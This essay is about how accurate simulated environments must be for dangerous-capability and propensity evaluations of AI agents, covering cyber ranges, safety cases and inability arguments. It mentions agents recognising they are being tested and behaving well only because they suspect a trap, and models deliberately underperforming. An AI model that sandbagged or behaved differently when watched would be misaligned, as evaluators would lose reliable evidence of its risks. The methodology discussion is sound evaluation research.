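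The limit is so much higher than the actual gap partly because it counts some failures more than once. A run that has already gone wrong at step 5 cannot go wrong again at step 20. Lobel and Parr take this into account by tracking how much the two environments still overlap after each step. The overlap is at least $(1-e)^H$, so the gap in success rates can be at most

$$1 - (1-e)^H = 1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 47.6\%.$$

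Lowering this limit would require further assumptions, because one case reaches it exactly. If every step always succeeds in the real network but only 98% of the time in the test, the overall success rates are 100% and 52.4%. In the example with 97% and 95%, the gap is smaller because most of the real attacks fail anyway, so errors in the test have fewer successes to turn into failures.

The gap is much smaller for shorter attacks. Over five steps, the same probabilities give success rates of 85.9% and 77.4%, a gap of 8.5 points. Retries also narrow the gap. If the agent can retry each of the 32 steps once, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, the success rates become 97.2% and 92.3%, about five points apart. Simply multiplying the step probabilities therefore exaggerates the effect for agents that can recover from their mistakes.

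The lemma limits the size of the error but not its direction. An evaluator who measures a 97% success rate per step in her test, and believes this is within two points of the truth, can conclude only that the real success rate for the whole attack is between 19.4% and 72.5%. That range is too wide for most decisions, even though an error of two points is small for most simulations.

The error does not have to be small everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions the strategy encounters in the simulation, instead of the worst error anywhere. If 31 of the 32 steps are right and one is wrong by 20 points, the final success rate is wrong by at most 20 points. An error in a part of the network that the agent never visits does not affect the result.

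*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, for simulators trained on data, improvement has to come from what the simulator is trained to get right, since Lobel and Parr's work suggests that better analysis cannot tighten the error bounds much. Similarly, an evaluator who builds an environment by hand would do better to check the few steps that nearly every attack passes through than to make the whole network slightly more accurate.

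### What the evaluator wants to know

Meeting the bisimulation conditions is enough to make a coarsening safe, but the conditions are stricter than many purposes require. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves that some coarse models are usable for planning even though no bisimulation links them to the detailed model. A coarsening that fails the conditions may therefore still be safe.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list five ways to coarsen a model, ordered from most to least detail preserved. The first, bisimulation, preserves the reward and the outcome probabilities of each step. The other four preserve, in order, the value of every action under every strategy, the value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, the best action and its value, and the best action alone. With the first four, the best strategy in the coarse model is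 also the best in the detailed one, but planning in a model that preserves only the best action can produce a worse strategy.

In one example, an agent moves around a small grid, and the state consists of its two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The colour affects only the penalty for changing the colour. A model that preserves the value of every action under perfect play must include the colour and both coordinates. If it only has to preserve the best action and its value, it can omit the colour, because a perfect player never changes it. An evaluator could therefore leave the colour out when calculating the best possible score, but would need it to predict the score of an agent that sometimes changes the colour for no reason.

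Simulation engineers make the question explicit by writing down an *experimental frame*, which a National Academies publication on modelling and simulation describes as the inputs to the system, the outputs of interest and the context of use. Zeigler and Sarjoughian (2002), in *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation*, illustrate it with a forest fire. Firefighters trying to stop a fire that is already burning need a detailed map of where it will be in about five hours, so their model must start from all the known data on fuel, wind and terrain. Planners deciding where to cut firebreaks need a model that covers a wider area at lower resolution, which they can run with many combinations of lightning, wind and rain. The output of each run may be a single yes or no for whether the fire reached the houses.

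Zeigler and Sarjoughian call a model valid in an experimental frame if no experiment the frame allows could distinguish it from the real system. A narrower frame allows fewer experiments, so a valid model is easier to find. For an AI test, the frame would have to include which tools the agent has, how long it may run and what counts as success. A simulated network without office emails might be valid for an agent that can only scan for open ports, but not for one that can read files.

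They also distinguish between degrees of validity. A model has *replicative* validity if it reproduces the behaviour that the real system shows under the frame's conditions. *Predictive* validity also requires it to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen, and *structural* validity requires it to work step by step and part by part as the real system does. If an evaluator's only evidence is that earlier agents scored the same in her environment as in a real network, she has shown at most that the environment replicates those results. She needs predictive validity to test a new agent that attacks in a different way.

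### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) combines the dependence on strategies and scoring in a single definition. The paper is about agents that learn a model of their surroundings to plan, but the mathematics also applies to a model that an evaluator builds.

Let $v(s)$ be an estimate of how much future reward state $s$ is worth. A planner can look one step ahead from each state by adding the expected immediate reward to the expected worth of the next state:

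$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right].$$

Here $A$ is the action that strategy $\pi$ chooses and $S'$ is the state that follows. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of strategies $\Pi$ and a set of estimates $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same result for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

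This allows a model to be quite wrong about transitions. Suppose an exploit gives the agent control of machine X half the time and machine Y the other half in the real network, but always gives control of X in the test. The total variation is 0.5, which would make the simulation lemma almost useless. But if X and Y are equally good starting points for reaching the payroll server, every estimate that rates them equally gives the same result in both models, and the error has no effect on the score. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the general point that a model can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

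Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging either set can never add to the models that qualify, and may rule some of them out. In symbols, if $\Pi' \subseteq \Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}' \subseteq \mathcal{V}$, then

$$\mathcal{M}(\Pi, \mathcal{V}) \subseteq \mathcal{M}(\Pi', \mathcal{V}'),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ stands for the models that are value equivalent to the real environment. If the sets include all strategies and all estimates, the only model left is a perfect one. At the other extreme, a model that has to be right about just one strategy can merge far more states than bisimulation permits, as *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

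### Why a more capable agent needs a better environment

A more capable agent has more strategies available, which enlarges $\Pi$. An environment that was good enough for its predecessor may therefore not be good enough for the new agent, even if the environment and the real network are unchanged.

Suppose the administrator's password, saved on number 17 of the 50 workstations in the earlier example, is the only way into the payroll server, and the evaluator has left it out of the test. Agent A takes over workstations but doesn't know how to extract saved passwords, so it would fail in the real network too, and the omission doesn't change its result. Agent B extracts the passwords from any ten workstations it captures. It would succeed 20% of the time in the real network but never does in the test. Agent C checks the login records to find which workstation the administrator used, then attacks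 that one. It would nearly always succeed in the real network if the records were accurate and the attack worked, but it also scores zero in the test.

The evaluator could correct the result for agent B without adding individual machines. She could count the captured workstations and give each new capture the right chance of yielding the password, given how many earlier captures had failed to yield it. The result would still be wrong for agent C, which doesn't choose workstations at random. To test agent C, she needs to represent a particular workstation and the login records that point to it. Each time the agent learned to do something new, she could safely leave out less detail.

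Omissions can also make a capable agent look more dangerous than it is. If the real company has software that raises an alarm whenever somebody extracts saved passwords, leaving the alarm out of the test won't change the score of agent A, which would never set it off. But the omission could let agent B succeed where the real company would have stopped it.

Greater capability does not always cause this problem. If the test environment has the right rewards and transition probabilities for every action that earlier agents took in every state they reached, a new agent that only recombines those actions in those states will also get the right score, however capable it is. The score may be wrong when an agent takes an action in a state where nobody has checked the result. A weak agent can do this too, as the clumsy player in the grid does when it changes the colour.

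An evaluator can use a test's logs to find omitted details that might have changed the result. If agent B searches ten workstations for saved passwords and finds none, it gets the same score as agent A, but its log contains ten searches that agent A never made. Before the evaluator reports that the two agents are equally harmless, she has to find out whether a real workstation would have had a saved password.

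## Where accuracy and detail cannot be told apart

Agent B searched ten workstations for saved passwords. The evaluator had left out the real administrator's saved password, intending only to omit a detail. But the test environment had to return something for each search, so it returned empty results, which falsely implied that the administrator had never saved a password.

A test environment for AI agents is more like a full-size replica of a house than a floor plan. A floor plan without furniture isn't inaccurate, because it is a description and nobody has to walk through it. But if an army builds a replica from that plan so that soldiers can practise crossing the house in the dark, the replica will have no furniture either, and a soldier who never trips over a chair in it will expect a clear path through the real house.

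### The argument

The case against a clean separation of accuracy and detail has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A test environment has to respond to every action the agent takes. An error message is a response, and so is nothing happening.
2. Where the environment lacks a feature of the target setting, it responds as if the target setting lacked that feature too.
3. If the target setting does have the feature, and the feature would have changed what happened, the response is false.
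4. An omission that affects the outcome is therefore also a false representation.

In symbols, let $R(a, x, y)$ be the real setting's response to action $a$. Here $x$ stands for the features that the environment includes, and $y$ for one that it leaves out, with $y = 1$ if the real setting has that feature and $y = 0$ if it doesn't. The environment has no access to $y$, so it returns $R(a, x, 0)$. If $y$ is really 1, the response is wrong whenever

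$$R(a, x, 1) \neq R(a, x, 0).$$

A cyber range without defenders is the most familiar example. If an agent scanned all 200 machines of a real company within a minute, the security team might disconnect it. In the range, the scan finishes and nothing happens. Leaving out the defenders makes the range behave like an undefended network, rather than one whose defenses are unspecified, however carefully its builders copied the machines.

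An evaluator can sometimes avoid this problem by stopping the run when the agent reaches a missing part, before the environment responds, and recording the result as undetermined. This works for a missing mail server, because a program can easily detect a request to it. It hardly works for a missing security team, which might have reacted to almost anything the agent did, so the run would have to stop at the first suspicious command.

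The argument also doesn't apply to features that the environment represents coarsely. Instead of simulating a security team, the evaluator could include a 10% chance per hour that the agent loses its access. This is a very crude model of a team, but it may be about right, and the range no longer behaves as if nobody were defending it. Because the false responses come from leaving out the defenders' effects, an evaluator who includes those effects may do no harm by leaving out the defenders themselves, with their names and shifts.

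### Abstraction and idealization

Philosophers of science have long debated almost the same problem. They call leaving things out *abstraction* and misdescribing them *idealization*. Much of the debate goes back to a 2005 framework by Martin Thomson-Jones, published under the name Jones. *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (Stuart and Kozlov, 2024) summarises his view that idealization "requires the assertion of a falsehood", whereas abstraction omits a truth without misrepresenting anything. *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* (Sánchez-Dorado, 2025) quotes his description of abstraction as "complete silence" about the missing features.

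Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, draws nearly the same line but points out how hard it can be to omit something from a mathematical model. His example is friction. A block sliding down a slope of angle $\theta$ accelerates at

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the friction. A physicist who "leaves out" friction writes $a = g\sin\theta$, which is the same equation with $\mu = 0$. On a 30-degree slope with $\mu = 0.2$, the simplified equation gives 4.9 metres per second squared when the true figure is 3.2. Whatever the physicist intended, the equation describes a slope without friction. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, she has imagined the friction away.

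She could have left the question open by writing $a \le g\sin\theta$, which is true however much friction there is. A running environment can't leave such a question open, because it must return one definite response to each action, but the evaluator can do so when she reports the result. If defenders could only have hindered the agent, its success rate in the undefended range is an upper limit on its success rate in the same network with defenders.

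Godfrey-Smith keeps the distinction by applying it to one feature at a time. A simple model of evolution may track how common each version of a single gene is and ignore the rest of the organism, which is abstraction. The same model may also idealize by assuming an infinitely large population with no mutations. He adds that abstraction is unavoidable in any description, whereas idealization is optional, since one could try to state only what one believes to be literally true. The builder of a test environment doesn't have that option, because she has to leave things out, and the environment will respond falsely wherever the agent's actions would have involved them.

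In *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?*, Jones (2008) argues that the answer to the title's question depends on what he calls "Absences Entail Properties", the assumption that any model that does not include a property includes its contradictory. If this were true, a model that omitted the temperature of an object at 300 kelvin would represent the object as not being at 300 kelvin. The model would then contain a falsehood, and every abstraction would be an idealization. Jones notes that ordinary speech seems to support the assumption, but some theories of properties count against it. David Armstrong, for example, held that a property must play a causal role, which would mean that there are no negative properties such as "not being white".

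The assumption seems false for descriptions. If an inventory of a company's machines omits the colour of the office walls, that doesn't imply that the walls have no colour. But a restricted version seems true of anything that responds to an agent. If one of the agent's possible actions would reveal or trigger a feature, an environment without a stand-in for that feature will behave as though the feature were absent. This doesn't depend on whether negative properties exist, because the evaluator only has to compare responses. The restricted version doesn't cover the colour of the walls. No command in a mock network reveals it, so leaving it out remains a pure omission.

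In Arnon Levy's approach, which Stuart and Kozlov also summarise, one representation is more abstract than another if it is less informative about the same thing, as "mammal" is less informative than "red-tailed chipmunk". By this standard, the accurate company network with five entries is more abstract than the one with 200 machines, because it can be used to answer fewer questions but leads to the same answers. The undefended range leads to a different answer from a defended one about whether the agent would have been caught, which is more like calling the chipmunk a reptile.

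Other philosophers doubt that the two can be kept apart in practice. Sánchez-Dorado discusses the maps of the Atlantic seafloor that the oceanographer Marie Tharp drew in the 1950s. Leaving out the water led Tharp to invent shadows, because she had only depth soundings and had to imagine how the mountains would look in sunlight in order to show them. Someone who builds a mock company without employees has a similar problem, because she must still decide what is in the employees' mailboxes and when they last logged in. If she leaves the mailboxes empty, the agent finds a company where nobody writes emails, so she has to make some up to avoid this.

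Sánchez-Dorado doesn't conclude that the distinction should be abandoned. Hancox-Li (2017), in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice*, is more sceptical. The paper responds to the political philosopher Charles Mills, who accepted abstraction in theories of justice but objected to idealization. Hancox-Li argues that either the distinction exists only relative to the modeller's purposes, or all models in political theory contain idealizations.

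For test environments, the first of these options seems right, but the agent matters as well as the purpose. The evaluator's question was the same both times, yet the missing password was a harmless omission for agent A and a false answer for agent B. Whether she has only left something out therefore depends on both the claim and what the agent can do, which she may not know until she has tested the agent.

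### An average that never occurs

Some faults are both omissions and falsehoods. Suppose the company's security team takes 10 minutes to cut off an intruder during office hours and 110 minutes at night, and intrusions are equally common in both periods. An evaluator who knows only the average, 60 minutes, builds an environment that cuts the agent off after exactly 60 minutes.

An agent that needs 45 minutes and one that needs 90 minutes would each succeed against the real company half the time. In this test, the 45-minute agent always succeeds and the 90-minute agent always fails, so the test exaggerates the danger from the faster agent and misses the danger from the slower one.

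The average response time of 60 minutes is correct as a description of the company, though it leaves out the variation. It becomes false when the environment uses it to time the simulated team's responses, because the real team never takes 60 minutes. It is therefore correct to say either that the evaluator left out the difference between day and night or that she got the response time wrong. Godfrey-Smith describes a related mistake in biology, where people treat a summary statistic as if it were a cause.

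She could improve the test by randomly choosing either 10 or 110 minutes. The test would then measure both agents' true success rate of 50%, as long as they attack at arbitrary hours. But an agent that waits for night would in reality have 110 minutes every time, so she would need to add a clock to the environment to measure that agent's success rate.

### Trace ingredients

Engineers test equipment for the Moon in imitation lunar soil, and they have to decide how closely the imitation should match real lunar soil. Gaier (2007), in the NASA report *The Need for High Fidelity Lunar Regolith Simulants*, warns that even minor ingredients can have serious consequences. For example, small amounts of sulfur can poison a catalyst, and metallic iron on the surface of extremely fine dust grains may make the dust much more toxic.

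Imitation lunar soil without sulfur could therefore match the real soil almost gram for gram and still give the wrong result for a machine that depends on a catalyst. The catalyst would react as if the Moon had no sulfur, so the machine would work perfectly in the test and fail on the Moon. Physical tests can also have this problem, not just software simulations.

Which ingredients matter depends on the use. Testing a machine that extracts resources from the soil requires an imitation soil with accurate chemistry, but the wear on spacesuit fabric might hardly depend on minor ingredients. In a 2008 version of the report, Gaier adds that the wear on some metal parts may depend heavily on them. An engineer who knew that minor ingredients didn't affect wear on the suit's fabric could easily be wrong in assuming the same about its metal joints.

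Gaier concludes that researchers must find out how sensitive a technology is to minor ingredients before they dismiss any as unimportant. An evaluator can do something similar by adding one feature, such as an alarm or a forgotten account, to her mock company and rerunning the test. If the score changes, she should find out whether real companies have that feature. This is one of the easier ways to look for harmful omissions because she doesn't need to run an agent in a real network. However, it only helps with features she has thought of, and it is less reliable if she adds them one at a time.

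### Parts that interact

Suppose the real company's login system locks an account after five wrong passwords, and a backup program uses one of the accounts every night. An agent that tries to guess that account's password locks it. The backup then fails, and the engineer who investigates discovers the intruder.

The evaluator's test includes an engineer who investigates failures, but neither the locking rule nor the backup. If the evaluator adds only the locking rule, the agent loses one account and carries on. If she adds only the nightly backup, it runs as usual. The agent goes undetected in both tests, so she might reasonably conclude that neither feature matters. But with both features, the agent would be caught. If she had left out 40 features, she would have to check 780 pairs, and some effects appear only when three or more features are present.

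It is hard to say which part of this environment is inaccurate. The engineer and every machine may behave exactly as real ones would. Collin Rice, a philosopher of science, argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that one usually can't divide an idealized model into accurate and inaccurate parts, because its assumptions interact and distort most of what it represents. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018), he also rejects the usual defence of idealizations, which is that they harmlessly distort irrelevant features and can be isolated from everything else.

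Rice's view is probably too pessimistic for much of an emulated network. Such a network runs the same software as the real one, and its machines communicate through fixed protocols. A web server will usually give the same reply to the same request whether or not a security team is watching, so an evaluator can check its behaviour separately. Rice's view fits the people in the environment better. The actions of employees and defenders depend on each other and on what the machines are doing. An evaluator can't check a security team's behaviour in isolation because it consists mostly of reactions.

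Rice suggests that universality can justify an idealized model instead. In physics, universality means that systems with very different details can show the same overall behaviour. An evaluator could apply this idea by building several mock companies that differ in the details she is unsure about. If the agent succeeds about equally often in all of them, those details probably don't matter much to the result. The comparison wouldn't reveal the effect of a feature missing from every version.

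The distinction between accuracy and detail is even harder to apply when a language model writes a file only when the agent opens it, because until then the file can't be counted as either present or missing.

### Adding a part and correcting a part

The best reply to the argument is that it covers only omissions that affect the outcome, and most omissions don't. A real company has a great many features that no agent's attack would involve. The evaluator can also leave out some features that an attack does involve by lossless coarsening, such as replacing 50 identical workstations with a count. If she omits only features of these two kinds, she can meaningfully call the environment accurate but not detailed.

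The evaluator can also deal with a known omission by narrowing her claim. Jones argues in a later paper, *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, that idealizing conditions help to determine what a hypothesis claims, and therefore don't make it false. For example, "The agent can take over this company" may be false if the company has a security team, but "The agent can take over a company like this when nobody defends it" may be true on the same evidence. But the evaluator can only add conditions she knows about. If it never occurred to her that an administrator might save a password on a workstation, she won't think to limit her claim to companies where nobody has. A narrow claim also may not help the person deciding whether to release the agent, if most of the companies at risk have defenders.

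The distinction also helps an evaluator decide how to repair an environment. If an exploit works too often in the test, she has to measure its success rate better and then change one number. If the security team is missing, she has to recruit people or write software to play its part, decide what they can see, and find out how quickly real teams react. Both faults could raise the agent's score by the same amount, but repairing them takes different skills and very different budgets.

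Adding a realistic part to a simulated environment may not make it more accurate. Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization*, question the common assumption that scientists can simply reverse an idealization, and they might be right. Suppose an evaluator adds a security team to a mock company whose network has no employees. The team notices the agent immediately because its logins are the only ones. In the real company, the team would have to pick them out from thousands of ordinary logins. The test was too easy before and is now too hard, and it may be no more accurate until the evaluator adds the employees as well.

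An evaluator can distinguish accuracy from detail if she judges detail by the environment's parts and accuracy by how it responds, including where a part is missing. She can count the parts without knowing anything about the agent, but to check the responses she has to specify which actions she is checking them for. The accurate company network with five entries passes this check if the agent only tries the stolen password and the evaluator counts the machines the password opens. The undefended range fails at the first action that would have made a real security team intervene, even if every machine in it is a perfect copy.

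## What a dangerous-capability evaluation needs from its environment

Leaving the security team out of a mock company makes an agent's success weaker evidence that it could attack a real company, because a real team might have stopped the attack, but makes its failure stronger evidence that it couldn't. An evaluator therefore has to decide what she wants to claim before she can work out which parts of the environment must be realistic.

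### "It can" and "it cannot"

Let $p_T$ be the agent's chance of success in the target setting and $p_E$ its chance in the test environment. The environment's error for this agent is

$$d = p_E - p_T,$$

which is positive if the test is easier than the target setting and negative if it is harder.

To claim that the agent can do something, the evaluator needs a lower bound on $p_T$. The agent's success rate in the test, $p_E$, is a lower bound if the test is no easier than the target setting, because then $d \le 0$ and $p_T \ge p_E$. To claim that the agent cannot do it, the evaluator needs an upper bound, which $p_E$ provides if the test is no harder than the target setting, since then $d \ge 0$ and $p_T \le p_E$. Both claims require a *one-sided error*, meaning an error that the evaluator knows can only go in one direction, but $d$ does not have to be small.

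A deliberately unrealistic environment can therefore be valid for either claim. To show that an agent cannot take over the company, the evaluator could give it a map of all 200 machines and the source code of every program, and switch off all the alarms. No real attacker would have all these advantages, so if the agent fails, that is good evidence that it would fail in reality. To show that an agent can reach the payroll server, she could install every security update and disconnect the agent at its first unusual command. A real company couldn't be this strict without repeatedly locking out its own staff, but an agent that succeeds under these conditions would probably succeed against an ordinary company.

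The disadvantage is that failure in the harder environment doesn't show that the agent would fail in reality, and success in the easier one doesn't show that it would succeed. An evaluator who can run both environments can use them to bound the agent's real success rate. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time in the harder one and 60% in the easier one, its real rate lies between those figures. If it does clearly better in the harder one, she has misjudged whether at least one of them is harder or easier than reality.

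Showing that an agent cannot do a task also requires more of the evaluator than showing that it can. One successful method is enough to show that it can, but a claim that it cannot must hold for every prompt, tool and budget that a real attacker might use. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Without that work, the test would have understated what the model could do for an attacker willing to spend two weeks on it. The evaluator also needs enough runs, because an agent that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

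*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) expresses the common view that evaluations can conclusively confirm a capability but cannot definitively prove its absence. This is right about the task in the test, but applying either a success or a failure to the target setting requires an assumption about how the test environment compares with it. For example, a success in an undefended network confirms very little about defended ones. A failure can be strong evidence that the capability is absent if the test was clearly easier than reality and the agent had better tools than any likely attacker, though it never amounts to proof.

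In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that UK AISI's test networks are easier targets than real ones, because they have no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. It therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already has network access. UK AISI could not make the network harder after the test, so it limited its conclusion to systems that are not obviously harder to attack than the network was.

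The model also failed on another network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run physical machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so UK AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The model's performance was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A failure at that limit would not show what an attacker who used more tokens could achieve.

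### "It is better than the last model"

For a comparison between models A and B, the evaluator needs to know which has the higher chance of success in the target setting. Subtracting each model's error from its score gives

$$p_T(A) - p_T(B) = \left[p_E(A) - p_E(B)\right] - \left[d(A) - d(B)\right].$$

If the environment inflates both models' scores by the same amount, the errors cancel and don't affect the comparison, however large they are. The ranking changes only if the errors differ by more than the scores do. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 50%. If the test is 30 points too easy for both, their real success rates are 30% and 20%, and A is still ahead. If it is 35 points too easy for A but only 15 for B, the real rates are 25% and 35%, and B is ahead. This could happen if A is fast and careless, B is slow and cautious, and the test lacks the alarms a real system would have.

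Evaluators usually test both models under the same conditions as a precaution. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare this to testing two aircraft wings in the same wind tunnel. The measurements are comparable, but they don't establish how either wing will perform in untested conditions. The same conditions can also produce different errors for each model, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared scaffold may suit some model families better than others.

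A comparison of two models also fails if the test is so easy that both get full marks, or so hard that both get none. UK AISI expects its undefended networks to become too easy for the most capable models, and so to stop distinguishing between them. The networks could still support claims about what weaker models cannot do.

### "It succeeds 30% of the time"

Estimating the damage an agent could do requires its actual success rate, not just an upper or lower bound. The environment therefore can't be easier or harder overall than the real one, because either error would change the estimate. Individual features can still be wrong if their effects cancel out. For example, an exploit that works too often and a security team that reacts too quickly might together produce the right rate for one agent, but probably not for a different agent.

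Even in a perfect environment, a few runs give an uncertain estimate of an agent's success rate. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three out of ten attempts, so a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on that one network runs from about 7% to 65%.

A success rate also refers to a population of targets. A 30% success rate could mean that an agent always defeats three companies in ten and never defeats the others, or that it has a 30% chance against every company. The two cases pose different risks to individual companies, but a thousand runs in one environment would not show how the risk varies between companies. An evaluator therefore needs to sample multiple environments.

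### "It would do it"

In a propensity evaluation, an agent may use an administrator's password that the evaluator has left for it to find. If the agent thought the password was there for it to use, the result shows little about whether it would steal one, even if the password and the server are exactly as they would be in a real company. Another difficulty is that the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

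Psychologists have faced this problem with human subjects. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on laboratory research into aggression, argues that whether results generalise depends on the meaning people give to the setting and their own actions, rather than on how closely the setting resembles daily life. An aggression experiment may therefore be adequate in a laboratory that looks nothing like a street if people believe they are really hurting somebody, but inadequate even in a convincing street scene if they think it is a game.

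An agent that resists an unusually strong temptation may still give in to a weaker one, because a very strong temptation may look like a trap and the agent may behave well only because it suspects one. Making a misdeed easier can therefore make an agent less willing to commit it. This means the error in such a test is less reliably one-sided than in a test of lock-picking, where making the lock easier to open rarely makes the agent worse at opening it.

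| Claim | What the environment needs | Errors it can tolerate | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do it | To be no easier than the target setting | Any amount of extra difficulty | A check that the agent didn't use a shortcut |
| It cannot do it | To be no harder than the target setting | Any amount of extra help | Every tool a real attacker would have, full elicitation and enough runs |
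| It is better than the last model | A bias that doesn't change the order of the models | Large errors that affect both models about equally | Matched conditions and a test that neither model finds trivial or hopeless |
| It succeeds 30% of the time | Accuracy in both directions | Small errors, or errors that cancel out | Many runs and a representative sample of targets |
| It would do it | The opportunities and apparent stakes of the target setting | No direction is reliably safe | Evidence of what the agent believes about its situation |

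### Easier in some ways and harder in others

Most simulated environments are easier than the real thing in some ways and harder in others. Suppose a mock company has no security team, which helps the agent, but runs unusually well-maintained software, which hinders it. Two agents, one noisy and one quiet, each break in 40% of the time in the test and 80% of the time at real companies. Once inside a real company, the noisy agent avoids detection 25% of the time and the quiet one 90%. The test therefore overstates how often the noisy agent would break into a real company undetected (20%) and understates how often the quiet one would (72%).

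| | Real company | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy agent | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% | 40% |
| Quiet agent | 0.8 × 0.90 = 72% | 40% |

In the same environment, the test makes the noisy agent look twice as capable as it is and the quiet agent only about half as capable as it is. The two get the same score, although the quiet agent is far more dangerous. The evaluator has to know how a new agent works before she can tell whether the test will overstate or understate its capability.

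She can avoid this by making all the errors bias the result in the same direction. For an "it cannot" claim, she would leave out the security team and replace the well-maintained software with software at least as easy to break into as any in the target setting. She should also consider what else she removed along with the defenders. Security software can have flaws, so a network without it may lack a way in that the real network has.

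Extra information or tools can lower a language model's score, even though a perfect agent would never do worse with them because it could ignore what it didn't need. For example, a model might spend half its budget reading the source code it was given and run out of time for the attack. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on the model's capability should therefore run the test both with and without the extras, and use the higher score.

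### The argument from inability

Developers rely on "it cannot" claims when they argue that a model is safe to release because it is too weak to do serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an *inability argument*. Developers may present it as a *safety case*, a format that British nuclear regulation formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

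*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) gives a detailed template for such an argument about cyberattacks. Several of the researchers worked at UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The argument starts from the objective that the system should pose no unacceptable cyber risk and proceeds in three steps.

1. *From the objective to risk models.* A risk model specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The system counts as dangerous if it brings this person up to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.
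2. *From risk models to proxy tasks.* The developer chooses tasks to stand in for the attack. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and the other for exploiting them. Each has a score threshold based on how well people at the different skill levels perform.
3. *From proxy tasks to evaluation.* The developer measures the system's performance, for example as an autonomous agent or as an assistant to human participants. She also has to argue that the testers elicited its abilities fully, and that it did not deliberately underperform.

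The template covers only known kinds of attack in this way. For attacks nobody has thought of yet, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and on the developer's ability to take the system offline. They point out that this does not work for an openly released model, because people can copy it.

They also advise developers to test the least demanding risk models first, reasoning that a system that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This assumes that what is easier for people is also easier for the system, which may be false for a model that writes excellent exploits but loses track of which machine it is on.

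Without its supporting evidence, the argument runs as follows.

1. If the system could raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level against real infrastructure, it would score above the threshold on the proxy tasks.
2. It does not score above the threshold.
3. Therefore it could not do so against real infrastructure.

The logic is valid. The first premise, which links failure on the proxy to failure in reality, restates the "no harder than the target setting" requirement.

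### Does failure on the proxy show inability?

Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the real capability. They add that the tasks are adequate if they resemble the necessary steps of the attack or strongly predict success at it. Correlation is the wrong test for this argument because it doesn't distinguish overestimating a capability from underestimating it.

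Suppose 40 out of 100 AI systems are dangerous, and an evaluator tests all 100 on two sets of proxy tasks. On set X, 30 of the dangerous systems pass and 10 fail, while all 60 harmless systems fail. On set Y, all 40 dangerous systems pass, but so do 10 harmless ones, which are false alarms. The correlation between passing and being dangerous is about 0.80 for X and 0.82 for Y. But 10 of the 70 systems that fail X are dangerous, whereas none of the 50 that fail Y are, so only Y supports an argument from inability.

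Capture-the-flag tasks are probably easier than real attacks in some ways and harder in others. They are easier because the solver knows that a flaw exists and usually nobody is watching. They are harder because a real attacker can look for a careless employee or a reused password, or pick another victim. The template covers some of these routes, such as targeted phishing, with separate risk models. This works only if the developer lists the routes and the attacker doesn't combine them.

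Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their approach. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its system happens to fail. Scores on separate tasks may not reflect what the system can do when it combines skills. An attacker such as a government might have private training data that lets it elicit more from the system than the evaluators did. The thresholds depend on studies of human participants, whose motivation and practical constraints may differ from those of real attackers.

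A test's budget may also be too small. The template's technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks. RAND's agents solved all of their challenges for less than $20 in total. If a test stops at a similar cost, an agent that fails it might still have succeeded with the full $1,000.

The remedy that Goemans and colleagues propose for imperfect elicitation is a conservative threshold, which amounts to a safety margin. If the test understates the system's real chance of success by at most $m$, then

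$$p_T \le p_E + m,$$

and the developer can still claim inability if $p_E + m$ is below the level she considers dangerous. This turns an error of uncertain direction into a one-sided one. The ten points that UK AISI gained from two weeks of work suggest that $m$ can't be negligible. But nobody can measure how much an unknown attacker would gain in six months, so the choice of margin remains a matter of judgement.

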